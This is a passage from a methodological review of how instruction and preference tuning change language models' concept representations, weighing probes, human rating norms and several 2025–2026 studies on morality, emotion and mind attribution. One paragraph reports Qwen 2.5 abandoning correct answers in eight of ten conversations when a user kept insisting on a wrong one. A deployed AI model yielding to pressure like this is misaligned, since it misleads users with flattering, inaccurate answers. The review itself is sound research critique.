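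To allow for chance patterns, the researchers also fitted each probe to shuffled ratings and subtracted the resulting share of explained variance from the probe's score. This baseline ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. A negative value means that the probe predicted worse than guessing the average rating, and subtracting it raises the final score. A difference in the baseline between two checkpoints could look like a change in what the model encodes, so a comparison should also report the unadjusted scores.

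A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) tested for this in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*. They built directions for 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, by averaging the differences between ten pairs of opposites. In Gemma 3 models, the positions of 301 words along these directions had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 with human ratings. The researchers then shifted each word's embedding along one direction and asked the model which of two opposites it associated with the word. Shifting *winter* towards "beautiful", for instance, made the model more likely to call winter kind. The directions therefore affect the model's answers, at least to questions of this type.

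None of this shows that the rated dimensions are the most important ones. The best evidence on that point concerns concreteness. In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025), 40 German speakers saw three nouns at a time and picked the odd one out, until they had covered all 9,880 combinations of 40 nouns. The researchers turned these choices into a table of similarities and compared it with tables from five language models. They then used regression to remove from each model's word vectors whatever concreteness could linearly predict. The match with people fell by 20.6% on average. Removing word frequency, length or spelling similarity had effects below 7.6%.

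The choice of words favoured concreteness in that result. The researchers took all 40 nouns from a single cluster of related words, the one with the widest spread of concreteness, which left less variation of other kinds for the models and people to agree on. The models were also old, such as BERT and GPT-2, and about four fifths of the match remained after the researchers removed concreteness. Concreteness seems to be one of the dimensions that people and models share, but the result doesn't show that it is the main one.

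The most direct evidence on morality comes from sparse autoencoders. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) searched two small Gemma 3 models for features whose activity followed the ratings collected by Troche and colleagues, which include morality. They found matching features for every dimension they evaluated, and for most dimensions the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with the human ratings. Picking the best of many features inflates these correlations a little, but with 750 words, chance alone would rarely produce one above 0.2. Some of the features also responded to words outside their dimension, so a feature that follows morality ratings may partly be following emotion.

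### Ratings that models match well and badly

Even where a model has a dimension, it may place words on it differently from people. In *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, Conde and colleagues gave eight models the original survey questions from the Glasgow norms and the Lancaster norms. For the Lancaster norms, people had rated nearly 40,000 words for how strongly they experience each thing through sight, taste, touch and other senses. The models' ratings matched human ratings fairly well on Glasgow scales such as valence and concreteness, less well on dominance and gender association, and much worse on the Lancaster scales. For example, Gemma-2-9B rated *lemon* 0.01 out of 5 for taste, while the human average was 4.45.

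Newer results suggest that model size explains much of this apparently strong support for the objection. A system trained on text can't taste, but GPT-4o still rated *lemon* 4.49. Chlapanis and colleagues had 21 models rate the Troche nouns. On the five sensory dimensions, the average correlation with people's ratings was −0.09 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.70 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.6. Size mattered much less for the group of dimensions that includes emotion and morality, where every model scored between 0.59 and 0.79. Ratings of bodily movement remained poor even in some of the largest models.

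Checkpoint studies will probably use small models, because those are the ones academic groups can afford to tune several times. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.74 on the group that includes emotion and morality but −0.16 on the senses, so a study of emotion or morality in such a model is much easier to justify than a study of taste or touch. The sensory scores may still understate what the model encodes, since Chlapanis and colleagues found internal features that tracked human sensory ratings in Gemma models whose own sensory ratings were poor.

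Models differ more from people when they aren't told which dimension to rate. Chlapanis and colleagues also gave models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or associations that came to mind for each. The instructions gave *hug*, *friends*, *joy* and *sun* as example answers for *sympathy*. A separate model sorted the answers into four categories: things people perceive or do, internal states and emotions, social situations, and verbal associations. The researchers then checked whether models and people used each category for the same words. The best model reached an average correlation of 0.38, while two groups of people would be expected to agree at about 0.97. Internal states and emotions made up 32.5% of people's answers but only 13.5% of those from Claude Opus 4.6, which gave more verbal associations than people did.

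On the 93 nouns that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when listing properties, so the choice of words doesn't explain the difference between the tasks. A model can therefore give human-like emotion ratings while rarely bringing up emotion unprompted. Human ratings are suitable for sorting a model's concepts but are a poor guide to which aspects of a concept it will use when it writes.

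Chlapanis and colleagues also compared two base models with their tuned versions, using the same prompt for both. The base models were somewhat closer to people, at 0.41 against 0.37 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.45 against 0.36 for Qwen3 8B. Their answers also referred to internal states more often, by 7 and 5 percentage points. Tuning might explain these differences, but the base models needed three worked examples to do the task. Choosing examples that emphasised one category shifted their answers towards it by 6 to 8 points, which is as large as the difference between the base and tuned versions.

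### What a model's own ratings measure

Asking both checkpoints to rate words, instead of examining their activations, would measure how they use a rating scale as well as how they represent the words. Psychologists have the same difficulty with people, some of whom tend to agree with any statement or pick extreme numbers.

Kriegmair and Wulff tried to separate the two influences. Ten models rated the same words on 14 scales, five times each, and the researchers split every rating into parts:

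$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \epsilon_{ijk}.$$

Here $y_{ijk}$ is the rating that model $j$ gave word $i$ on its $k$th attempt, and $\mu$ is the overall average. The term $\tau_i$ is how far above or below that average the models as a group rate the word. The bias term $\beta_j$ is a model's tendency to rate every word high or low. The idiosyncrasy term $\iota_{ij}$ is the consistent difference in how one model rates one word that remains after accounting for these two terms, and $\epsilon_{ijk}$ is random variation between attempts. For example, a model has a bias if it rates every word one point higher for morality than the other models do, and an idiosyncrasy if it does so only for *tax*.

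Idiosyncrasy accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, but only 4.8% for valence, compared with 22.6% for arousal and 34.0% for gender association. The models' ratings were therefore largely similar for how pleasant words are, but differed much more for how exciting they are. A model's unusual ratings on one scale were also easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on the other scales than from other models' unusual ratings.

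The bias term covers only one kind of response habit, shifting every rating by the same amount. Another is using a narrower part of the scale. In an invented example, *murder*, *table* and *happiness* are at −4, 0 and 4 on the valence direction in both a base model and its tuned version. The base model rates the words 1, 5 and 9, while the tuned model rates them 3, 5 and 7. Both average 5, so neither has any bias as the equation defines it, and the whole difference counts as idiosyncrasy. A researcher with only the ratings would probably report emotional flattening, although the representations are identical. Correlating each model's ratings with human norms wouldn't reveal the problem, because a correlation doesn't depend on how spread out the numbers are.

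All ten models had gone through instruction tuning, so these results don't show how a base model would use a scale. It would probably use one differently. A base model continues text, so the number it puts after "Rating:" depends partly on which numbers usually follow such questions. A tuned model has learned to answer the question, and it may also have learned to hedge or refuse. Kriegmair and Wulff planned to resubmit the question with a scientific justification if a model refused. In the property-listing task, Chlapanis and colleagues couldn't parse more than half of the base models' answers to the standard prompt.

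Researchers can reduce these effects. Conde and colleagues averaged all the numbers on the scale, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, and this average generally agreed better with people's ratings than the single most likely number did. Asking the model which of two words is more pleasant, with the pair shown in both orders, avoids the scale. But of these approaches, only comparing activations doesn't depend on how the model turns its representation into an answer.

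### What an average rating leaves out

An average rating is most informative about agreement among raters when it is near an end of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, if a word's average is 4.8, its raters must have nearly all agreed. The standard deviation of ratings with average $m$ can't exceed $\sqrt{(m-1)(5-m)}$, which is 0.87 when $m$ is 4.8. A word with an average of 3 can have a standard deviation anywhere from 0, if everyone chose 3, to 2, if half chose 1 and half chose 5.

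One remedy is to drop the words that raters disagreed about and see whether the result holds. But this may remove much of the middle of the scale and leave little more than a comparison of two extremes. Sense-specific ratings are better where they exist, because the researcher can then give the model a sentence that uses the word in the sense the raters had in mind.

People appear to agree slightly less about abstract words than concrete ones, as might be expected when they can't settle what *freedom* means by pointing at it. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz, 2026) used a large set of free associations, in which people wrote the first three words that came to mind for each cue. Across 7,619 nouns, people's associations were more alike for concrete words, but the correlation was only 0.166 after allowing for the number of senses each word has. Concreteness therefore accounts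 for less than 3% of the variation in how widely people share a concept.

The choice of raters probably matters more for some subjects than for others. The Glasgow raters came from one university's community, and the morality ratings come from English-speaking crowdworkers with an average age of about 35. Durstewitz also tested 25 social, political and economic words and found that people who differed more in age had less similar associations for ten of them, most clearly for *ethnicity*, *education* and *society*. The correlations were at most about 0.2, but these words are close to the ones that matter in a study of moral concepts, and a different set of raters might order them differently. Researchers can repeat a valence analysis with a second norm from another population, but for morality they mostly depend on a single norm.

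Another objection is that words have no fixed meaning outside a context. *Shot* is frightening in a news report and harmless in a café. People who rate an isolated word have to imagine a context, and they may imagine different ones. If the published score is effectively an average over typical uses, the closest counterpart in a model is an activation averaged over many natural sentences. *Where meaning lives* fits this idea, since activations averaged over 50 sentences predicted ratings best, though a single question about the word's meaning did nearly as well. Natural sentences have a drawback in a study of safety training, because a sentence about a murder contains other words that the training may also have affected. Using both neutral and natural sentences would show whether the choice matters.

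### Ratings that overlap with each other

When two ratings rise and fall together, it is hard to tell from a regression which of them explains a change. In the German study, concreteness and imageability correlated at 0.93. In a regression with these two predictors, the standard error of each one's effect is $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$, or about 2.7, times what it would be if they were unrelated. Getting the same precision would take more than seven times as many words.

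Unreliable ratings make this worse. Conde and colleagues point out in their practical guide to model-made norms that the correlation between two measures can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Arousal ratings have a reliability of about 0.69, so their correlation with even a perfectly reliable measure can't exceed 0.83. A regression that controls for arousal will therefore remove only part of its real effect, and some of the rest will appear as an effect of valence or morality. The problem is smaller for valence.

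More words and better ratings would solve these statistical problems, but the overlap inside the model is harder to deal with. Kozlowski and colleagues compared how their 28 scales correlated with each other in people's ratings and in the embeddings of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. The two patterns matched closely, at 0.82. Three underlying dimensions captured 40–55% of the variation in the embeddings, and the first was good versus bad, as it usually is in people. A transformation that makes the directions more independent reduced the match with human ratings by about 20%, which suggests that the overlap is part of how the model represents meaning.

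In their interventions, shifting a word along one direction also changed the model's answers on other scales, and the change was larger the more closely the two scales' directions aligned. If safety training makes the model treat *betrayal* as less pleasant, the word will probably also move on any moral direction that overlaps with valence. A regression can estimate the effect of morality at a fixed level of valence, but the model may have no mechanism that moves one without the other. A finding that "moral words changed more" would then describe which words changed, but would not be evidence that training acted on morality itself.

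Frequency is easier to separate. Researchers can match words on it, and the layers where it is most readable come before those for valence and concreteness, so an effect that appears only in later layers is less likely to come from frequency alone.

### Filling gaps with ratings from a model

Only 750 nouns have morality ratings, and a chatbot could rate thousands more in an afternoon. If that chatbot is the tuned model under study, the reasoning becomes circular. For example, safety training might shift words at random, regardless of how people rate their morality, and also cause the model to rate the shifted words as more morally important. Sorting words by the model's ratings would then put many of the shifted words in the moral group, so moral words would appear to have shifted more.

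A simple case shows the size of this error. Let $M$ be a word's human morality rating and $S$ its shift, uncorrelated and each with a standard deviation of 1. If the tuned model's rating is $R = M + 0.5S$, the correlation between $R$ and $S$ is $0.5/\sqrt{1.25}$, or about 0.45. Most researchers would consider that a strong result, but it would be entirely an artefact of $R$ containing $S$.

Using the base model instead of human ratings risks the same false flattening as sorting words by their positions on the base model's valence direction. A tuned model from another company is safer, but not fully independent. In the property-listing experiments, models from different companies resembled each other much more than they resembled people, perhaps partly because they were trained similarly.

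Conde and colleagues advise researchers to supplement human data with model-made ratings, but not to rely on them for words that no person has rated. They also stress checking the ratings against human ones that the model can't have seen in training, because a model may reproduce a published list well and still do badly on new words. Within those limits, model-made ratings are reasonable for secondary checks, for controlling for variables such as familiarity, and for choosing which words to send to human raters.

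Collecting new human ratings is less expensive than it sounds. Conde and colleagues estimate that a person can reliably rate about 1,000 words an hour, so getting 25 morality ratings for each of 2,000 verbs and adjectives would take about 50 hours of work. The main difficulty now is that online raters can have a chatbot fill in their answers. The guide suggests checking whether anyone's ratings resemble a popular chatbot's more than they resemble the other raters'. Norms from 2013 and 2017 don't have this problem because they predate ChatGPT.

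### What a better design can fix

Using activations addresses the problem of response habits, and using human-made ratings addresses circularity. Researchers can also test whether the model represents a dimension before looking for effects of tuning. They would fit a probe for each rating at every layer of the earlier checkpoint, and continue only with ratings that the probe can predict for new words. If a rating passes this test but is unrelated to the shifts, the null result is informative because the model already represented that dimension.

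The overlap between morality and emotion will remain, because it exists in people's ratings and probably in the model too. It will also remain possible that tuning acts on a property the usual norms omit, such as how much of a mind people think a thing has.

Researchers can still estimate how much the ratings miss. If the shifts from two runs with different seeds correlate at 0.6, about 60% of their variance is stable and the rest is noise. If the ratings and controls together predict 15% of the variance for words left out of the regression, another 45% is a consistent effect of tuning that they don't capture. A remainder this large would show that the objection is right about that model, and researchers could look for the missing dimension among the words with the largest unexplained shifts.

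## The view that tuning alters some kinds of concept more than others

Preference comparisons cover some subjects often and others hardly at all, so tuning probably affects some concepts more than others. *The Value Axis* (2026) gives a simple example. The researchers used DPO to train models to always pick one preferred word from a list. They then examined a direction in activation space that they interpret as the model's sense of whether it is on the right track. Training moved the preferred word higher along this direction, even in ordinary sentences, although the DPO loss does not refer to the direction. As a control, they measured the same change for 49 other words that had no preference signal in that model.

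DPO can therefore change how a model represents a particular word, at least when the training singles that word out. Ordinary preference data doesn't single out one word. It contains thousands of mixed comparisons, so any effect on moral concepts, or on concepts of things with minds, would have to come from all of them together. Two research groups have looked for such effects.

### Eighteen concepts before and after preference tuning

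In *MENTIS*, Saha, Raina and colleagues (2026) compared instruction-tuned checkpoints with preference-tuned ones in four model families of 7 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 2, Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3. Their prompts came from LITMUS, a benchmark that Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Alignment Quality Index (AQI)*. The original LITMUS has 10,000 one-line prompts. The safe half comes from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and the unsafe half from sets of harmful requests and hate speech. Saha and colleagues describe a larger version with 20,439 prompts and 18 representative concepts, including *justice*, *peace*, *protest* and *war*. Each concept counts as normative (to do with values) or factual.

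Their main measure, T1, is meant to capture how much the activations rotate between one layer and the next. A prompt of $T$ tokens gives a table of activations at each layer, with one row per token. The researchers reduce each row to 64 numbers and subtract the average row, which gives a matrix $C_\ell$ for layer $\ell$. They then compute

$$M_\ell = \frac{1}{T}\,C_\ell^\top C_{\ell+1}, \qquad S_\ell = \frac{M_\ell - M_\ell^\top}{2}, \qquad \text{T1}_\ell = \lVert S_\ell \rVert_F.$$

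The entry of $M_\ell$ in row $i$ and column $j$ measures how closely the $i$th number at one layer and the $j$th number at the next vary together across tokens. If the next layer leaves the activations unchanged, or multiplies them all by the same factor, $M_\ell$ is symmetric and $S_\ell$ is zero. Rotating the activations makes $M_\ell$ asymmetric. $S_\ell$ contains only the asymmetric part, and T1 is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A concept's shift is T1 in the preference-tuned checkpoint minus T1 in the instruction-tuned one, averaged over the prompts associated with that concept.

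Normative concepts shifted by 1.74 on average and factual ones by 1.47, a difference of 18%. The gap between the categories was 1.8 times the typical spread within them (Cohen's $d$ = 1.8). In OLMo 2, *justice*, *peace* and *protest* also shifted by different amounts, although all three concern values. Saha and colleagues show these three shifts in a chart without giving the numbers. They conclude that preference tuning reorganises some regions of meaning more than others.

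T1 is an odd basis for this conclusion because it describes a whole prompt. The shift for *war* is the average shift of the prompts about war, including all their other words. The kind of prompt matters too, since safe prompts shifted more than unsafe ones in all four families. In OLMo 2 the average shift was 0.0059 for safe prompts and 0.0042 for unsafe ones, a difference of about 43%, compared with 18% between normative and factual concepts. Differences between concepts could therefore come partly from how many of their prompts are exam questions. Comparing concepts separately within safe prompts and within unsafe prompts would test this.

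As the formula defines it, T1 also depends on the scale of the activations. Suppose each activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers with variance $\sigma^2$, and the next layer rotates them by an angle $\theta$. Then T1 is $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma^2|\sin\theta|$. With $\sigma = 1$ and a rotation of 10°, T1 is about 0.25. If tuning makes all activations 10% larger, T1 rises by 21% to about 0.30, roughly the same effect as increasing the rotation to 12°. Preference tuning could therefore change T1 without changing any angle. The published code might correct for this with a rescaling step that the formula omits, since Saha and colleagues report baseline torsion of 0.97 to 0.99, and unscaled values from different models would be unlikely to agree so closely.

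### The case of *war*

The concept that shifted most was *war*, which the benchmark labels factual. Its shift must be above the normative average of 1.74, so it is at least 1.8 standard deviations above the factual average. Saha and colleagues take this as evidence that T1 isn't just reproducing the benchmark's labels, but it is also evidence that the labels are a poor way to sort concepts.

Human ratings might have predicted this case better than the label "factual", which doesn't describe emotional content. People find war unpleasant, so the word's valence rating would be near one end of the scale. A morality rating might also help, since a word can score high on it without naming a value.

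Valence and morality each explain the shift in *war* better than the label does, but neither obviously explains the whole set of shifts. In OLMo 2, *faith*, *protest* and *extremism* also had unusually large shifts, while *hate*, *fraud* and *drugs* had moderate ones. If unpleasantness were the cause, *hate* and *fraud* should have shifted about as much as *war*, and *faith* should have shifted less. Moral content wouldn't easily explain why *fraud* shifted less than *war*.

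Saha and colleagues suggest that the concepts that shift most are ones whose moral status people dispute. This fits *protest* and *war* better than *fraud*, which almost everyone condemns. But they proposed it after seeing the results, and LITMUS has no score for how disputed a concept is. The spread of individual ratings in rating norms could serve as a rough score. If raters disagree about *protest* and agree about *fraud*, that spread should predict the shifts better than the average rating does.

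Even a careful analysis of these 18 concepts couldn't settle the matter. With so few, a rating has to correlate with the shifts at about 0.47 to be statistically significant, and an observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.04 to 0.78. Detecting a true correlation of 0.3 with 80% probability would take about 85 concepts. A regression on valence, concreteness, morality and all their interactions would have seven predictors, which is too many for 18 concepts. Even seven predictors made of random numbers would explain 41% of the variance on average.

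The choice of concepts is another limitation. Saha and colleagues discuss concepts such as *kill*, *violence*, *hate* and *power*, but no neutral, concrete ones such as *spoon* or *river*, so the set varies too little in valence and concreteness for a test. When they looked at ordinary content words instead, *also* shifted most in both OLMo 2 and Mistral, and *allow*, *step*, *additional* and *helpful* were near the top. Few people would call these words moral or emotional. They may rank highly because of the kinds of prompt they occur in, but that could also explain a high rank for *war*.

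### Which checkpoints and which numbers

For OLMo 2, Saha and colleagues compared the checkpoint saved after SFT with the one saved after DPO, which isolates preference tuning well. The other pairs are much less clear. In their appendix, they list Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 as both the instruction-tuned and the preference-tuned model, and they do the same with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They name no checkpoints for Tülu 3.

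If the team had compared these models with themselves, the shifts should have been almost zero. Its own test of identical models gave shifts below 0.0001, whereas safe prompts in the Mistral pair had an average shift of 0.0078. The appendix may list the wrong names. Until someone corrects it, nobody can tell which training stage separates the two Mistral versions or the two Llama versions, so OLMo 2 is the only pair that clearly provides evidence about preference tuning, though it doesn't isolate safety training.

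The reported sizes are also inconsistent. Saha and colleagues say in their limitations section that the shifts are 0.002 to 0.008, less than 1% of the baseline. A shift of 1.74 would nearly triple that baseline, so the category averages must be on a different scale, which the paper doesn't explain.

The spread has a similar problem. A gap of 0.27 and a $d$ of 1.8 imply a standard deviation of 0.15 within each category. But the team also reports a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.64, to show that torsion separates concepts better than other measures do. With a mean of about 1.6, that implies a standard deviation of about 1.0. If this spread applied to the same shifts, $d$ would be below 0.3, and the difference between normative and factual concepts would be small. In any case, a large coefficient of variation isn't evidence of a good measure, because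 random noise also varies from concept to concept.

The confidence interval for $d$, from 1.2 to 2.4, looks too narrow. Eighteen concepts split evenly between the categories would give an interval of about 0.7 to 2.9. The published interval is close to what 72 independent observations would give, so the analysis may have counted each concept once for each of the four models. But the shifts of a concept such as *war* in two models aren't independent if both come from the same prompts.

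Borah and colleagues report a result that supports the same view. They measured how well a model's activations separate safe responses from unsafe ones within each of seven categories of human values. After RLHF, the separation score fell by 0.01 for information seeking, 0.10 for justice and rights, and 0.11 for empathy and helpfulness. Several researchers worked on both papers, so this isn't independent confirmation. The scores also don't follow from the published formula, which averages two components, one of them inverted. With equal weights, the listed components give 1.11 for information seeking and 1.41 for justice and rights, but the published scores are 0.84 and 0.59. Unless the team rescaled the components without mentioning it, the order of the two categories should be reversed.

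The evidence from these two papers is therefore weak. *MENTIS* is valuable mainly for its question and its OLMo comparison, which another group could repeat with several hundred rated words and a measure that doesn't depend on scale.

### Concepts of things with minds

*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) is a more carefully controlled study of what a model treats as having a mind. It used a psychological questionnaire on anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human-like minds in other things. Respondents rate, from 0 to 10, how far a cheetah experiences emotions, for example, or how far the ocean has consciousness. The original items cover animals, technology and natural things such as mountains and the wind, and the team added some about chatbots and humans.

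The researchers examined how instruction tuning changed the relation between mind attribution and safety in Llama-3-8B. In each checkpoint, they computed a direction for each concept as a difference of means. The safety direction runs from responses that comply with harmful requests to responses that refuse them. The mind-attribution direction runs from questionnaire answers that deny a mind ("I don't think the average robot…") to answers that affirm one. Two directions are unrelated if the angle between them is 90°, and partly opposed if it is larger.

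The average angle across layers was 100° in the base model and 110° in the instruct model. After tuning, affirming that a robot or a fish has a mind looks a little more like complying with a harmful request and less like refusing one. Kim and colleagues made the same comparison for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want, using correct and incorrect answers about characters in stories. That angle was 86° in both versions, so instruction tuning didn't move everything related to minds away from safety.

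A placebo test makes the result more convincing. The researchers kept the subjects of the questionnaire but replaced the mental attributes with physical or functional ones, such as a robot's durability or a cheetah's speed. The relation to the safety direction didn't change significantly, so mentioning robots or animals doesn't by itself explain the effect. The safety direction also doesn't seem to come from requests about machine consciousness. When another language model rated how far each of the 260 harmful requests presupposed human-like qualities in the AI, all but a few got the lowest possible score.

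The placebo does not rule out that instruction tuning moved implausible claims in general away from refusal. Many of the mind-affirming answers are implausible, such as the claim that a mountain has free will, while a robot's durability is uncontroversial. A better control would add false claims unrelated to minds, such as the claim that a car has lungs.

*Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (March 2026), an earlier version of the team's analysis, reported angles at layer 32, the last layer. There, the angle for mind attribution rose from 97° to 122°, while the angle for theory of mind fell from 85° to 77°. The contrast between the two is sharper at this layer, but theory of mind no longer looks unchanged. The March paper also included a control with different subjects and no mental attributes, and its angle moved significantly in the opposite direction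 from mind attribution. Some change in angle is evidently normal when a base model becomes an assistant, and the shift for mind attribution stands out for its direction as well as its size.

The significance tests treat the 32 layers as independent observations, but each layer builds on the output of the one before, so the very small $p$-values overstate the certainty. Resampling the questionnaire items would be more informative, because the mind-attribution direction is based on only 18 questions.

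It is also unclear which direction changed more, because Kim and colleagues computed the safety direction and the mind-attribution direction separately in each checkpoint. The safety direction may have changed more, since a base model hasn't yet learned an assistant's habit of refusing. The angle between the two directions could then widen even if every similarity among the concepts of animals, machines and people stayed the same. Comparing the mind-attribution direction in the base and instruct models would help to distinguish these cases. The effect also may not come from preference tuning, because the study compares a base model with an instruct model.

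### How the models' answers compare with people's

Kim and colleagues also compared the questionnaire answers of three instruct models with those of 500 US residents. The models' average rating for animals' minds was 4.04, well below the human average of 6.25. Their average ratings for chatbots, natural things and technology were close to people's. When the researchers weakened the models' safety training, the models attributed more mind to every kind of non-human entity.

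The averages hide large differences between the models:

| Entities | People | Average of three models | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 6.25 | 4.04 | 6.23 | 3.02 | 2.92 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 2.41 | 5.65 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Natural things | 2.36 | 2.26 | 5.73 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Technology | 1.86 | 1.88 | 4.84 | 0.82 | 0.01 |

Llama rated animals almost exactly as people did, so the low average for animals comes entirely from the two Gemma models. Llama also attributed much more mind to chatbots, mountains and machines than people do. The averages for these three groups seem to agree with people's ratings only because Llama's ratings are far too high and the Gemma models' are too low.

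The researchers measured the angles only in Llama because they had no access to the pretrained Gemma checkpoints. They therefore found the change in angle in a model that doesn't underrate animals, and didn't measure it in the models that do. The change in angle and the low ratings may still have a common cause, but the study doesn't connect them within a single model. It also doesn't include the base model's answers to the questionnaire, which would show whether instruction tuning lowered Llama's ratings at all.

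### What follows for rating norms

If tuning affects mind attribution, a study that uses the usual norms could miss the effect. *Cow* and *cup* are both concrete words with little emotional or moral content, so they would get similar ratings for valence, concreteness and morality. If tuning shifted the model's concept of *cow* but not *cup*, a regression on those ratings would leave the difference unexplained.

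A difference between kinds of concept could also be attributed to the wrong property. Words for people and their actions tend to involve both minds and morality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a word's shift depends only on how much of a mind people attribute to the thing it names, and that mind ratings correlate with the shifts at 0.4. If mind ratings also correlate with morality ratings at 0.5, morality ratings will correlate with the shifts at 0.2, even though morality has no effect of its own. With 750 nouns, that correlation would be highly significant, and the team would report that tuning changes moral concepts.

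A rating of mind or animacy would prevent this mistake, but the large collections don't offer an obvious one. None of the nine scales in the Glasgow norms measures either. *Where meaning lives* lists the types of feature in psychNorms, from affective to sensory-motor, and names neither mind nor animacy. NoRaRe, a database of word norms and ratings in nearly forty languages, has no variable called animacy. The closest large set may be Diveica, Pexman and Binney's socialness ratings for 8,388 English words, which appear in *Psycho/Neurolinguistic Databases & Resources*, a list on James Reilly's website. Socialness is a poor substitute in the cases that matter most here, because a wedding is highly social but has no mind, and a lizard presumably has some sort of mind but little social meaning.

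The anthropomorphism questionnaire can't serve as a norm either, because it asks about free will for fish but intentions for cows, so a difference between the two scores could come from the animal or the attribute. A team would need to search smaller, specialised norms or ask raters the same question about every word. The second option is practical, since 25 ratings for each of the 750 nouns with morality scores would take about 19 hours at the rating speed that Conde and colleagues estimate.

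Even a good mind rating might not predict how far tuning shifts single words. In the placebo test, statements about a cheetah's speed didn't shift significantly relative to safety, while statements attributing minds did. Tuning may have changed how the model handles the claim that a cheetah has feelings without changing its concept of a cheetah. To find out, researchers would have to measure the word in a neutral sentence and in sentences that attribute thoughts or feelings to the animal, then check whether the mind rating predicts the shift in both.

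## The view that tuning keeps concepts intact and alters how they are used

If tuning can change how a model handles claims about a cheetah's feelings without changing its concept of a cheetah, the same might be true of *murder*, *grief* and every other concept. On this view, a model learns its concepts in pretraining, from far more text than any later stage provides, and tuning only changes when a concept becomes active and what the model does next. For example, a tuned model that refuses to help with a poisoning still needs the concept of poison to recognise the request. Sorting words by human ratings would then show little change in how similar the concepts are to one another, but might show a large change in how strongly the model activates each one.

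Some early support came from Lee and colleagues (2024), who found that DPO left in place the vectors in a model that promote toxic text and made small changes across the network that bypassed them. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for a similar pattern in factual knowledge. They gave base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B true statements and false ones, such as "Seattle is in France". They then copied activations from a true statement into a false one to find the layers and words where a change would flip the model's verdict. These locations were nearly identical before and after tuning, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher in the Llama family.

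Activations from the base model also worked when Du and colleagues copied them into the tuned model. The reverse often failed, so the tuned model had apparently kept the old representations and added new ones. The direction separating true from false statements was very similar in both versions, while the direction for refusing a request was different. This fits the view if truth counts as a concept and refusal as a way of responding. However, the tuned versions had gone through either SFT or all of post-training, so the study can't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

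### What a change in use consists of

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, give the distinction a precise form. They study behaviours such as repeating text, but their formula is just as useful for thinking about concepts. It approximates the probability that a model shows a behaviour on input $x$ as

$$p(x) \approx \sigma\left(\beta \cdot [z(x) + \tau]\right), \qquad z(x) = U^\top h(x).$$

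Here $h(x)$ is the model's rescaled activation, $U$ is a small set of directions related to the behaviour, and $z(x)$ is the input's position along those directions. The weights $\beta$ determine how strongly that position affects the output, and $\tau$ shifts the threshold.

Wang and colleagues call a change in $U$ rewriting and a change in anything else reweighting. Suppose $U$ holds the directions a model uses to tell dangerous things from harmless ones. Rewriting would change what the model treats as similar to a knife. Reweighting could make a question about kitchen knives activate the concept of danger more strongly than before, which is a change in $z$, or make the same level of danger enough to trigger a warning, which is a change in $\beta$ or $\tau$.

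### Twenty-one emotions in base and instruct models

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compares emotion concepts in the base and instruct versions of six model families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model read short third-person passages that conveyed one of 20 emotions, such as guilt or hope, or were neutral, a 21st category. Jeong averaged the final-token activations for each category, subtracted the average of all 21, and computed the cosine between every pair of categories. This gave 210 similarities per model, taken from the layer where the categories were furthest apart.

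In five families, the base and instruct tables were very alike, with rank correlations of 0.985 for Mistral 7B, 0.975 for Qwen 2.5, 0.950 for Llama 3.1, 0.922 for SmolLM2 and 0.918 for Llama 3.2. The spread of the similarities also barely changed. Jeong concludes that tuning leaves a well-developed emotion geometry essentially unchanged.

These correlations are hard to interpret without knowing how much the tables vary by chance. The instruct version of Llama 3.2 resembled the larger Llama 3.1 instruct model (0.919) as closely as it resembled its own base version (0.918). One could estimate the chance variation by building two tables for a single checkpoint, each from half of the passages, and correlating them. If the result is also about 0.92, tuning may have changed nothing in Llama 3.2, whereas 0.99 would mean there was a real change.

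Jeong also argues that differences in behaviour arise downstream of the emotion concepts. When a user kept insisting on a wrong answer, Qwen 2.5 abandoned its correct answer in eight of ten conversations and Llama 3.2 in two, yet the two models' emotion tables correlated at 0.81. This is weak support, because there is little reason to expect a tendency to abandon correct answers under pressure to show up in the relations between guilt, hope and calm.

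### What a high correlation can hide

A single correlation for the whole table can hide a large change in one concept, because each emotion appears in only 20 of the 210 pairs. Suppose tuning completely rearranged the similarities between *guilty* and the other 20 emotions but left the remaining 190 pairs unchanged. If the new similarities were unrelated to the old ones but equally spread out, the expected correlation would be about 0.90, the share of pairs that didn't change (190/210). The actual correlation for Llama 3.2 is only slightly higher.

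Changes to a few words are even harder to detect in a larger table. Among the 750 nouns with morality ratings, 20 words appear in 14,790 of the 280,875 pairs. Tuning could scramble the relations of the 20 most strongly moral nouns and the overall correlation would still be about 0.95. Anyone who reported only that correlation would conclude that tuning had left the concepts intact, even though it had changed the ones most relevant to a study of moralizing. The score $D_i$ avoids this problem because it is calculated separately for each word. For the rearranged *guilty*, it would be close to 1.

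The choice of similarity measure can also hide changes. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) compared layers within a model using several measures. Most of the middle layers of Qwen3-8B looked almost the same under linear CKA, a standard measure that compares whole sets of activations. Measures based on smaller groups of activations showed differences between those layers.

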